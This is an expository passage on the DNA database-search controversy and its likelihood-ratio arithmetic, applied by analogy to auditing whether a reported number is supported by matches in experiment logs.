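In *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*, Balding and Donnelly (1996) argued that the search makes the DNA evidence slightly stronger, because it rules out everyone else in the database. They imagined a database of everyone on earth. If exactly one person matched, that person would have to be the source, yet correcting for the search would make the match worthless, since a search of the whole world was certain to find someone. They added that a defense lawyer could ask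 for a needless database search and then claim that its failure to find anyone else had weakened the case.

They accepted that the *overall* case may be weaker after a database search, because there may be no other evidence against the suspect. A lack of other evidence lowers the prior odds but does not lower the likelihood ratio.

*The Evidential Value in the DNA Database Search Controversy* (2003) notes that both sides had used likelihood ratios and still reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. *Forensic Identification* (2012) gives formulas for both. Suppose that one of a million people left the sample, that each is equally likely to have done so, and that 1,000 of them are in the database. With a one-in-a-million profile and a single match:

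| Question | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the matching person the source? | 1 to 999,999 | about 1,001,000 | about 1 to 1 |
| Is the source anywhere in the database? | 1 to 999 | 1,000 | about 1 to 1 |

The likelihood ratios differ by a factor of about 1,000, the size of the database, but so do the prior odds. The answers agree because, once everyone else in the database is ruled out, the source is in the database only if it is the person who matched. Balding and Donnelly acknowledged that the questions differ in this way, but argued that a court cares only about the first because only the suspect is on trial.

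### Does the argument apply to logs?

The DNA literature is about people and crime scenes, so it applies to experiment logs only by analogy. An auditor who searches a whole log usually wants to know whether *any* experiment produced the number. This is like asking whether the source of the DNA is anywhere in the database, and even Balding and Donnelly accept the smaller likelihood ratio for that question. Searching more entries therefore does weaken a match.

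Suppose a search of a log with *N* entries finds *k* matches. Assume that if the claim is supported, each entry is equally likely to be its source, and that each unrelated entry matches independently with probability *q*.

- If the source is in the log, it must be one of the *k* matching entries, which has probability *k*/*N*. The other *k* − 1 entries match by luck, with probability *q*^(*k*−1).
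- If the number is fabricated, all *k* entries match by luck, with probability *q*^*k*.
- The chance that the remaining entries don't match is the same in both cases.

Dividing the first result by the second gives

likelihood ratio = *k* / (*N* × *q*),

which is the number of matches found divided by the number expected by chance. In the DNA example, one match where chance predicts 0.001 gives a ratio of 1,000. In a log of 100,000 entries where chance predicts 250 matches, a supported claim would produce 251 on average, for a ratio of 1.004. If chance predicts 2.5 matches and the auditor finds only one, the ratio is 0.4, so the match counts slightly *against* the claim. Copies of the same entry inflate *k*, so the auditor should remove them before counting.

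*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) makes a similar distinction in the original dispute. It argues that a match remains strong evidence when the expected number of chance matches is far below one, as with modern DNA profiles, but becomes weak evidence when that number is far above one. In unrestricted searches of large logs, it is usually far above one.

Even if a log contained every value that a project had ever computed, and only one of them matched the reported number, the author could still have made the number up. This differs from the example of a worldwide DNA database. Somebody must have left the DNA at the crime scene, so ruling out other people increases suspicion of those who remain, whereas a fabricated number has no source in any log.

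Balding and Donnelly's reasoning does apply when the auditor knows that a number is genuine and wants to know which run produced it. Each run that doesn't match then makes the remaining runs more likely to be the source.

Their argument also implies that the order in which the evidence is found shouldn't matter. If the same person matches the DNA and a weak eyewitness description, the case is equally strong whichever came first. So in principle, an auditor who finds 87.4 in run 137 and then judges how well the paper's wording fits that run could reach the same conclusion as one who named the run in advance.

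That judgment is hard to make fairly. Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, also reject giving a match less weight because it was found by searching. But they warn that identifying a suspect this way may taint evidence collected later, because everyone now knows whom it is expected to implicate. An auditor who has seen the matching value has the same problem when deciding whether "final_v2" is the run the paper describes.
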